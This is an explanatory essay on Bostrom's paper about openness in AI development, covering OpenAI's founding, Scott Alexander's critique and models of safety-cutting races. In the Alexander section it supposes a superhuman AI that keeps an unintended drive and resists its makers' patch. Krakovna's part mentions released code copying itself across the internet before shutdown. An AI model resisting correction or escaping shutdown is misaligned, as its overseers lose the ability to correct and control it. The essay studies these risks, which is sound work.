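# Bostrom's "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development"

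## OpenAI's founding and the dispute over openness, 2015 to 2017

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) is a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about whether the world benefits when developers of artificial intelligence share what they know. Bostrom was then a professor at Oxford and the director of its Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity. Unless he specifies otherwise, he uses "openness" to mean promptly releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He separately considers openness about a developer's safety methods, capabilities or goals.

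Bostrom was already well known for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every field. Bostrom argued that such a system might arrive soon after AI reached the human level and might then be too powerful for anyone to stop. He also argued that its goals could easily leave no room for people. He calls the challenge of designing AI systems that do what their designers intend the "control problem". It is harder to solve in a "hard takeoff", where AI jumps very quickly from modest to superhuman ability, because the designers have little time to notice a mistake, let alone fix it.

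### The launch and the founders' case

OpenAI's founders included people who took these worries seriously. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In May 2015 Sam Altman, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory that many regarded as the field's leader.

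OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company that would advance AI in whatever way was most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and it would share any patents with the world. Its funders had committed $1 billion. OpenAI also hoped that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", in the wording now on its website. That wording has changed since the launch-day copy, which Conn (2015) posted in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. In that copy, the phrase ends "as is possible safely".

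Altman and Musk made their case more fully in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, long extracts of which appear in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*. Musk said there were two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and that "probably many is good". In a passage that Bostrom later quoted, he said that if everyone has AI powers, then no one person or small set of people can have an AI superpower. He also wanted AI to be an extension of its user. In remarks that Elektor Magazine reprinted, he said that email, social media and phone apps already make people superhuman in effect, and that people think of these tools as part of themselves. Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said that anyone would be able to use them, rather than just, say, Google.

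Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil. Musk called it an excellent question that they had debated quite a bit. Altman answered that a great many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, just as humans, most of whom are good, together contain the bad ones. He thought a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else would be worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

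Altman's answer works only if the many AIs are roughly equal in strength, since otherwise the well-meaning majority cannot contain the rest. The AIs also have to do what their owners want, or the owners' good intentions hardly matter.

### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 17 December, six days after the launch. He thought the Dr. Evil question was the wrong one because both sides of the interview talked about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, as if it were a microwave. If Dr. Evil had usable control of the first superintelligence, Alexander wrote, the proper response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because that is more control than anyone has a right to expect.

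He proposed a different pair of characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy the human race, and he will test his system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had always been that the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, which would make the race unfair.

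Publishing removes that advantage. Suppose Dr. Good's team discovers the basic principles of AI and holds off from building a superintelligence until the safety work is done, but puts its findings on the internet in the meantime. Dr. Amoral, with no talent of his own, can download them, run them on his supercomputer and get there first because he is willing to go ahead. Alexander concluded that in a world of open research, the most careless person alive determines how fast AI advances, because everyone can exploit existing designs to the full and he will be the first to do so.

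Alexander defended both of the argument's premises. He based his case for a hard takeoff on evolution. It took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. On a scale of animal intelligence that puts modern humans at 100, he guessed that cows would score 90, chimpanzees 99 and *Homo erectus* 99.9, so nearly all the differences that matter in practice are at the very top of this scale. He also suspected that human intelligence is limited mostly by mundane biological constraints, such as the size of head that can fit through a birth canal, which don't apply to computers. Once researchers had the principles for a cow-level AI, further progress might only require simulating more neurons.

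This is suggestive, but weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from people accumulating knowledge over many generations, while their brains hardly changed. And a jump that looks sudden on an evolutionary timescale could still give engineers decades to work.

His example of the control problem was Google Maps, which still occasionally told someone to drive off a cliff, even though excellent engineers had worked on it for years and tens of millions of people tried it out every day. Google can patch a map, but an AI more powerful than its makers might work out that they never meant it to have a certain drive, keep the drive anyway, and resist the patch. Tests on a system with the intelligence of a cow would also reveal little about a superhuman one, which has many more ways to cause trouble. He concluded that safety work has to be done slowly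 and before the jump to superhuman AI, and that open release takes away the time for it.

If takeoff is slow, much of this no longer applies. There would probably be many AIs at about the same level, and people could adjust them until they cooperated. The pressing question would then be who controls them, and Alexander granted that OpenAI's model "makes the most sense" here. If control is easy but takeoff is fast, Dr. Evil becomes a real threat after all, since he could overpower a government before it had time to react, so Alexander thought nobody should hand him the research. Openness is clearly better only if progress is slow and control is manageable.

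Even there he thought the gain was modest. People had once feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. He argued that the poor would get AI too, though perhaps not the best version, because software costs almost nothing to copy. He also expected a government to step in if it saw a company growing to a quarter of its own power. He would prefer constitutional government to a secret takeover of the world by Google, but he did not think such a takeover was nearly as bad as human extinction. A defender of OpenAI has most room to disagree with this part of the essay, because it relies on governments noticing in time and being willing to act, and it gives little weight to an irreversible takeover.

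The founders took that possibility very seriously. In February 2016 Musk wrote to his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy.

### The emails of 2 January 2016

Alexander ended by hoping that OpenAI's leaders had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. They had at least discussed one: Altman had written to Musk in June 2015 that they would keep discussing what to open-source and what to hold back. In November, in an email that OpenAI later published, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. An early draft of the launch announcement promised to share the group's work "with an exception for safety". Altman mentioned none of this when he told Levy that anything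 the group developed would be available to everyone.

Alexander's essay reached the founders directly, in an email exchange that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email congratulating him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket. Accounts of the exchange identify the sender as Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head, although the early public copies black out the name. The sender said he had seen Musk and others from OpenAI praise open-sourcing AI in interviews, and he presumed Musk realised that this was no cure-all for the safety problem. He wrote that there were many good arguments that the approach was very dangerous and might increase the risk to the world, linked to Alexander's essay for some of the more obvious ones, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

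Musk forwarded the message to Altman, to OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, and to its research director, Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever replied within the hour. He fairly summarised Alexander's argument that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous to build the unsafe kind. He disputed neither premise, but added that this person would need an overwhelming amount of hardware, which considerably reduces the number of people who could do it.

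Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to start being less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

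OpenAI (2024) quoted this email to show that Musk had never understood the mission to mean open-sourcing human-level AI, but it ended the quotation just before the parenthesis, where Sutskever defended openness as a way to hire. In public, the founders had defended openness as a protection against concentrated power. Hiring was already a major concern for them. On launch day, Altman had warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's staff, and Musk had told the team that recruiting the best people was their most important consideration. If a laboratory publishes to attract researchers, it has a reason to stop once it can attract them in other ways.

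Sutskever's plan also has a gap just where Alexander was most worried. Closing in time requires knowing that the time has come, and a hard takeoff is by definition the case with the least warning. If a few basic principles are most of what a careless rival needs, the early publications may already contain them. (Bostrom's paper takes up the question of when a project should close.)

By March 2016 the founders were ready to tell a reporter some of this. In a statement for *Wired* that he cleared with Musk, Brockman said that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He said OpenAI would still give away the benefits of all its research.

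### The argument in 2016 and 2017

Criticism continued in 2017 with the essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, which presents OpenAI with a dilemma: either its research bears on superintelligence or it doesn't.

If OpenAI becomes a credible competitor, DeepMind loses its comfortable lead, and with it the freedom to stop and check its work when it suspects it is close to something dangerous. Each team trusts itself more than the other, so each has a reason to skip some safety steps to keep the other from launching first, and seeing one team hurry makes the other hurry too. By publishing its results, OpenAI also helps more competitors appear, some of whom may care less about safety than DeepMind does.

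The essay's author thought the research was more likely irrelevant to superintelligence. In that case, publishing it was a public good, but OpenAI would still be drawing money and attention away from the long-run problem. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had just given OpenAI $30 million, its largest grant to date, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was joining OpenAI's board. The grant was larger than the funder's recent grants to four AI safety organisations combined, including the Future of Humanity Institute.

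Only part of this is an argument against openness. A completely secretive OpenAI would have raced DeepMind just as hard and could have taken the same grant. Publication brings in many more competitors, as Alexander argued.

Several readers replied in the comments that the greater danger was one company or government with a monopoly on AI, and that OpenAI existed to prevent it. This repeated the founders' case but did not address the claim about safety. One commenter gave a better reply, listing arguments for openness while admitting to being torn. The commenter argued that secrecy also encourages races, because people who suspect a hidden breakthrough will start secret projects of their own, or try to sabotage and steal from the first one. The commenter also argued that if a race is coming anyway, it is better for every competitor to have the best available control methods. Those methods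 may work only on the system they were designed for, so a laboratory might have to share its technology to share its safety work.

This argument addresses the essay's own concern by offering a way for openness to make even careless teams safer. It doesn't help if a Dr. Amoral receives the control methods and ignores them. Another commenter objected that giving away a technology to prevent a race also makes it the minimum every competitor must have.

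Bostrom's paper appeared midway through this dispute. He finished it in April 2016, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016*, and the institute issued it as a technical report. By August, the AI researcher Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, had listed the paper, OpenAI's launch and Alexander's essay as parts of one discussion, on which people working on AI safety disagreed. The journal *Global Policy* accepted the paper on 25 November 2016, put it online on 9 February 2017 and printed it in its May 2017 issue, according to Bostrom's publication record at Oxford.

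Bostrom wrote that he knew of no earlier academic work directly on the question. He cites Levy's interview but not Alexander's essay. The people he thanks for comments include DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, whose company's lead OpenAI had set out to challenge. He also thanks Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was working at OpenAI by the time the journal version appeared. Sutskever wrote his email in response to Alexander, about three months before Bostrom finished the paper, so OpenAI's plan to become less open did not originate with Bostrom's paper.

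## The 2017 paper on where openness helps

Alexander and OpenAI's founders mostly argued about whether a laboratory should share its work at all. Bostrom divides that choice into several. A developer can share its source code, scientific results, data or safety techniques, and it can also reveal what its systems can do and what it plans to do with them. It can be more or less open about each. In 2016, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest work, sometimes with the code, and people who changed jobs carried ideas between companies. Bostrom calls this a high degree of openness but not the highest possible, because a laboratory could also hire out its employees to rivals as consultants, or install cameras and microphones so that outsiders could follow its research conversations and management meetings.

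Bostrom judges the long-term effects of openness by how it would affect two problems. These are the control problem and what he calls the political problem, which is how to ensure that the people or institutions that advanced AI empowers use it for the common good. Solving one does not solve the other, since a dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would have solved the control problem but not the political one. Openness could affect both by speeding up AI development, letting more outsiders take part, or tightening the race between developers, which worries him most.

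### Openness and the incentive to do research

One person's use of an algorithm doesn't leave less of it for others, so free code can spread at very low cost. Bostrom expected the short-term effect of more openness to be positive but small, because so much was already public.

Incentives start to matter over a period long enough for new research. A company that has to give away its discoveries can't charge much for them, so it may spend less on research. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter in the 1940s have described this trade-off, in which monopoly profits make existing products too expensive but also fund the development of new ones.

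Companies would still have some reasons to do research even if everyone shared everything. A company that does its own research stays skilled enough to use other people's, which economists call "absorptive capacity". It also gets a head start, because rivals need time to copy an idea, and it may profit just from being the first to know that something has become feasible. Or it may own a "complementary asset", something that the idea makes more valuable. In Bostrom's example, a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore profits from its own deposits even if every other mine copies the technique. Researchers also like to publish because it shows how good they are, and the most capable young ones have the most to gain. Letting them publish therefore helps a company hire, which is the self-interested reason for openness that Sutskever had mentioned to Musk.

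If a law or a professional norm pushed all developers to share, research spending might fall as profits fell. But inventors would no longer have to negotiate rights to overlapping patents, and researchers at different companies would duplicate less of each other's work. Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger. He thought a slight slowdown in progress might be worth accepting because people would get existing technology sooner and more cheaply, though a large slowdown would outweigh that gain.

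Bostrom is more confident about the effect of a single laboratory voluntarily sharing more than is profitable. Its competitors keep their patents and secrets, so they seem to have as much reason to invest as before, and everyone can use what the laboratory gives away. He concludes that this would plausibly speed up progress. He assumes that the laboratory would otherwise have spent the money it gave up on consumption that has no effect on technology. This assumption favors his conclusion, since a company with less revenue may well have to cut its own research.

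Even with this assumption, giving inventions away can reduce growth in the long run. Bostrom cites a model that the economist Gilles Saint-Paul published in a journal in 2003. The 2002 working-paper version, *Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation*, describes an economy where companies invent products for profit and philanthropists invent products and give away the designs. Companies charge a markup over cost, while competition keeps products made from the free designs at cost. The philanthropists' labour costs the economy nothing, and each new product makes the next one cheaper to invent, so their inventions help growth. But consumers also spend more of their income on the cheaper products, so a new commercial product earns less and companies do less research. Growth always rises at first, but in the long run the economy can lose more commercial inventions than it gains free ones.

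Whether this happens depends on how profitable the companies are. If μ is the ratio of a commercial product's price to its cost, philanthropy can raise long-run growth only if

$$\mu + \mu^{-\mu/(\mu-1)} > 2.$$

At a markup of 40% (μ = 1.4), the left side is 1.71, and it doesn't reach 2 until the markup is a little over 70%. Below that markup, philanthropy lowers long-run growth. In one of Saint-Paul's examples, the markup is about 43% and the economy grows by 1% a year without philanthropists. Adding philanthropists equal to 1% of the workforce lowers long-run growth by 0.38 percentage points. People are also worse off overall in this example, even though the gains come before the losses. The damage is greater if the philanthropists copy existing commercial products or invent things that only they want.

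The model applies only partly to AI research, because its free goods are finished products that compete with commercial ones for the same customers. It also assumes that a patented product helps later inventors exactly as much as a free one, so it leaves out the main benefit people claim for open science, that other researchers can build on published work more easily than on secret work. Saint-Paul's philanthropists are much more like a laboratory that gives away a finished chatbot than one that publishes a theorem. Bostrom similarly thinks a philanthropic funder would probably still speed up progress if it shared theory or better research methods rather than a product with direct commercial rivals.

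### Whether faster progress is good

Bostrom thinks advances in AI would be beneficial in the near and medium term. Road accidents were killing about 1.2 million people a year, for example, and self-driving vehicles could eventually prevent most of those deaths. He lists several dangers, including autonomous weapons, political surveillance and failures of complex automated systems, but he thinks good effects are perhaps equally plausible in each area. Better surveillance might suppress crime as well as dissent. He expects AI to affect jobs much as earlier automation did, with large gains overall and serious harm to some workers. This prediction is reliable only to the extent that AI resembles earlier machines.

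He would make an exception for the code of autonomous weapons, which he had not heard anyone propose releasing. But it is hard to make many such exceptions, because basic research in deep learning looks for general methods that serve harmless and harmful applications alike.

The value of developing superintelligence sooner depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers a person-affecting view, which gives strong priority to people now alive, and a time-neutral view, which counts the wellbeing of all generations equally. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence could greatly reduce the death rate, even a small delay would matter a great deal on the person-affecting view. On the time-neutral view, a delay of a few years hardly matters compared with existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential.

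Faster progress could increase this risk because it leaves less time to solve the control problem, and Bostrom doubts that safety research would speed up equally. Safety researchers would share most of their work anyway, so they gain less than others from additional openness, and their work may be harder to divide among many scattered contributors. He also thought the safety field was probably growing faster than the rest of AI, in which case waiting would increase its share of the total effort.

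On the other hand, an earlier superintelligence might prevent non-AI catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or the release of an engineered organism. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and to increase it if not. But a high risk from AI is a reason to wait only if waiting lowers it, and this conclusion leaves out how much it would. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, includes that effect. In his model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. If that risk is one in a thousand, another year of safety work has to raise the chance of a safe launch by more than 0.1%. That is a small improvement, but nobody has a reliable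 estimate of either number.

Bostrom concludes that faster progress looks good on the person-affecting view and uncertain on the time-neutral one. He considers both effects relatively weak, because a bit more openness would not change the arrival date of superintelligence by much. This is convincing for the time-neutral view but less so for the person-affecting view, where a small change in the date can matter a lot. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths at 170,000 a day, so if superintelligence could prevent most of them, getting it one month sooner might save up to five million people.

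The 2026 paper describes what the person-affecting view implies. Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the risk that it kills everyone. This holds for risks up to about 97%. It may still be better to wait while safety improves. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under the paper's simplest formula is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and a little over nine years for a starting risk of 50%.

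Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that developers should move quickly until they can build an advanced AI system, then pause briefly before fully deploying it, because safety researchers learn fastest once they can test the actual system.

This strengthens the case for speed on the person-affecting view, but not the case for openness. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, and he notes that tight competition leaves less room for this. If openness brings superintelligence a few months sooner but eliminates the leader's lead, it could leave even people who want to get there quickly worse off.

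*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the time-neutral side of the 2017 argument unchanged. When Bostrom posted the paper on a discussion forum, he explained that he had also planned a time-neutral analysis but had left it for future work, "which might never get done". He denies that his models imply any particular policy, and he does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be one part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom should take responsibility for which analysis he chose to publish first, especially since his earlier work had done so much to make people care about the far future. Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

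People who take the long view also disagree about whether existential risk should be their only concern. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, attributes to Bostrom the principle that it should be, and rejects it on the grounds that many actions can change the long-term future in other ways. If this is right, the political problem deserves more weight than he gives it, because openness could affect who holds power in the long run even if it doesn't change the risk of extinction.

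### The case for outside scrutiny

Openness also lets outsiders work on AI systems. They can study a system to make it more powerful as well as safer, but Bostrom gives two reasons why safety might gain more.

Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. If they overestimate what their system can do, they soon see it fail, but if they overestimate how safe it is, they may not find out until there is an accident. Outsiders who don't share the group's optimism can correct it. Bostrom compares this to the debate over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which epidemiologists from a neighbouring field disagreed with the researchers closest to the work.

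His other reason is that safety is a public good. The developer keeps much of the profit from a more capable system, while everyone benefits from a safer one, so people who don't share in the profit have relatively more reason to work on safety. Bostrom admits that volunteers have other motives too, and that improving capabilities might be more fun or a better way to show off.

Bostrom offers no measurements for either claim. The point about self-deception seems stronger, because it doesn't require outsiders to have better motives than the developers. It also doesn't require a developer to publish everything, since the developer can give some outsiders the detailed access they need. He recommends this kind of partial openness, with outsiders helping with a project's safety work and supervising its plans and goals.

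The public-good argument could count against openness for a group that is exceptionally altruistic and careful, because less conscientious outsiders would dilute its focus on safety. But Bostrom warns in a note that most groups will probably see themselves this way whether or not they are, so the exception is an easy rationalisation for secrecy. The warning also applies to Alexander's Dr. Good, since every laboratory would think it was Dr. Good and its own opinion is poor evidence that it is.

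### Safety methods, goals and capabilities

Bostrom is most positive about sharing safety methods, which he says "seems unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much about everything else. A commenter on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* suggested that control methods work only on the system they were designed for. If so, it may be hard to share them without revealing too much about that system.

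Binder argues that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors who want to survive would still accept larger risks than are good for humanity. For example, a developer might be willing to launch a superintelligence only if the chance of disaster is below 20%. With his own methods the chance is 40%, so he holds back. If someone gives him methods that reduce it to 15%, he launches, and the world faces a danger that it would otherwise have avoided. But a developer who would have launched anyway, like Alexander's Dr. Amoral, becomes less dangerous if he uses the better methods.

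Bostrom also generally welcomes openness about values, goals and governance. It should help projects whose goals appeal to many people, and it could build trust. Competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. But good intentions are easy to announce, and competitors may not believe them. They would have firmer grounds for trust under some of Bostrom's other suggestions, such as holding shares in one another, running joint research ventures, or letting a neutral third party monitor everyone's progress.

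Bostrom sees both benefits and risks in openness about capabilities. If developers reveal what their systems can do and what they expect next, society can prepare, and more money can go to safety when the danger is real. A government could also see when to take over a leading project, although publishing code makes a takeover harder because the technology spreads so widely that there is less to seize. Bostrom is unsure whether a takeover would be good, since that depends partly on who would otherwise be in charge. In one model, a race between developers is more dangerous when they know more about each other's capabilities.

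Developers might also choose whom to tell. Bostrom describes two views on this without taking a side. Technocrats might prefer to inform only scientists and officials, citing Europe's fight over genetically modified crops as an example of what happens when the public gets involved. Supporters of direct democracy would answer that the matter is too important to leave to programmers, executives and government insiders.

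In August 2016, Krakovna simplified this scheme into strategic information, such as goals, forecasts, timelines and the membership of ethics boards, and technical information, such as papers, data and code. She read Bostrom as saying that openness about strategic information is likely to be beneficial in both the short and the long term. Her reading is more positive than what he wrote, because forecasts belong to the category about which he reached mixed conclusions.

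She adds more on the technical side, where Bostrom mostly treats science and code together. She argues that researchers need papers and data more than code, and that papers and data are less dangerous to share because it is hard to reconstruct a working program from them. Releasing all the code for a human-level AI would be extremely unsafe, because anyone with enough computing power could run it, and it might copy itself across the internet before anyone could shut it down. But she thinks releasing no code would also be a mistake, partly because researchers want recognition and need to replicate each other's results, and because some code could help with safety.

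The 2017 paper gives the example of the objective function, the part of a program that defines the system's goal. A developer could publish it but keep private the optimiser, the part that works out how to achieve the goal. The public could then check whether the goal reflects society's values without learning how to build the system.

The idea suits a system whose designers write its goal in a form people can read. It suits today's language models less well, because they learn much of their behaviour from text and from ratings of their answers. The few lines of code that define success in training reveal little about how the finished model will act. Even a perfectly clear objective would not solve the control problem, since the system might not pursue it. Krakovna also acknowledged that it is hard to verify how much a company shares, or to enforce either openness or secrecy. She suggested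 that the leading companies start by agreeing on guidelines for what they expect one another to publish.

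## The 2017 paper on how openness could make the race more dangerous

Bostrom's main objection to publishing code and science is that it would leave developers closer together in the last stages of the race to superintelligence. A developer can be ahead because it has better algorithms, more computing power or better data. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and he would expect more developers to have AI close to the best. A careful developer then has less room to do anything that would slow it down or make its AI perform worse.

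Bostrom gives the example of a control method with a part that may depend on the details of the finished system, so that nobody can complete it in advance. If this part takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI is functional, a developer with a nine-month lead can do the work and still be three months ahead. A developer with a two-month lead would end up four months behind a rival that skipped the work, and might lose its chance to influence what happens next.

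In the other example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. On the same hardware, the unsafe system would do a year of the safe one's work in less than four days. A developer in a close race could lose by accepting this handicap. One with a large enough lead in technology or computing power could accept it, perhaps only until it found a more efficient control method or persuaded its competitors not to launch unsafe systems.

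One reckless competitor is enough to cause the problem. If each team independently had a 5% chance of being willing to launch without adequate safeguards, the chance of at least one such team would be 23% among five teams and 92% among fifty. These figures are only an illustration, because real teams influence one another. Bostrom adds that a larger group would also find it harder to agree to hold back. Alexander made a similar point with Dr. Amoral. Bostrom's version requires only that the control method take longer than the leader's lead, not that AI jump suddenly to superhuman ability.

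Openness could also shorten the six months, because developers who use the same published design can divide the control work, but the reckless team would still have to wait for that work to be done. Racing may also damage safety work because, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), many safety methods, including tests for dangerous abilities, depend on AI staying within a certain range of capability.

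### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) had already modelled such a race mathematically. In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level.

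A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins if *e* is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that everyone's capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up has to go just below *s* − Δ to win, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader is secure once these are equal, which happens at

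$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe without falling behind.

Averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
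|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, even their own. Each team then has the same chance of winning as any other, and has to weigh the small improvement it would get from cutting precautions against a more dangerous AI. Once teams know how capable they are, weak ones have more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This is why Bostrom had mixed feelings about openness on capabilities. But the last row shows an exception, which Armstrong and colleagues also noticed. When there is less enmity, teams can be safer if they know everyone's capabilities than if they know only their own.

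The model has no variable for publishing code, but a smaller μ is a reasonable substitute, since sharing code makes the teams' capabilities more alike. When two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, halving μ from 2 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. Going from two teams to five has about the same effect.

### Later models of the race

Newer work supports the claim that more competitors mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, and the risk goes up. With enough competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching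 AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that a catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

In the same model, giving each firm more resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, because they can spend some of the extra on safety. Free research saves firms money, so openness might make the race safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many.

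The finding that information is dangerous has held up less well. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is somewhat higher, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high risk constant racing is no longer stable. In the middle case, a firm may hold back because its rival would notice if it sped up and would start racing too. Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide new models until release, because one firm can then build a lasting lead before the other reacts. Armstrong's model leaves out this benefit of transparency because its teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other.

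This result also weakens Bostrom's claim that a close race removes the option of pausing. In the cooperative outcome, a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety waits for its rival to catch up, and then both go slowly because a disaster would end both firms' profits. But each has to believe that the other will stop. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), supposes that each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, two rational firms race until there is a disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop.

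Both papers model only two firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same simplification and acknowledges that the real race may have more players. Such models can show that two close rivals might restrain each other, but they don't cover what happens when openness brings in twenty more, any of which might be the type that never stops.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), an older generalisation of Armstrong's model, reaches a mixed conclusion. Here the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. Public capabilities are then safer than private ones, except when a small lead nearly decides the race. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut their precautions drastically when they learn that they are close. If published science makes rivals more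 alike, they will more often discover that they are close. Similarly, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model in which a wider gap between bitter enemies is more dangerous.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from human players too. They chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds of a game, and falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. This slightly favours openness, if openness keeps weaker developers from falling far behind.

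A leader can also share discoveries with one rival instead of everyone. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and in exchange the leader gives it other discoveries. This can prevent a race altogether, but only if the leader still has unpublished discoveries to trade.

### Who gains power

Bostrom agrees with Musk that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI. He is less sure whether openness would help or hurt those who are already powerful, because that depends on whether computing power or ideas are scarce.

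If computing power is scarce and everyone has the algorithms, influence goes to whoever can pay for the hardware. This would roughly preserve the existing distribution of wealth and power. A small group might discover a crucial algorithm by chance, but it is less likely to gain control of most of the world's computers. Bostrom's argument depends on computing power being fairly widely distributed. If a few companies owned most of it, publishing the algorithms would allow few others to compete with them and would do little to prevent a monopoly.

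If hardware is plentiful and ideas are scarce, openness favours small groups. Bostrom illustrates this in a note. Suppose that building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and that a researcher finds any given one at a rate of *r* per year. In *y* years, a lone researcher finds it with probability *p* and a group of *n* researchers finds it with probability *q*, where

$$p = 1 - e^{-ry}, \qquad q = 1 - e^{-rny}.$$

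Since the AI needs all *k* ideas, the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If *r* is 0.01 and *y* and *n* are both 10, *p* is about 9.5% and *q* about 63%. When three ideas are missing, the group has a 25% chance of finding them all and the lone researcher less than 0.1%, so the group is about 293 times as likely to succeed. When only one is missing, it is about 6.6 times as likely. Publication reduces the group's advantage in this way because it gives everyone the earlier ideas, leaving fewer to find.

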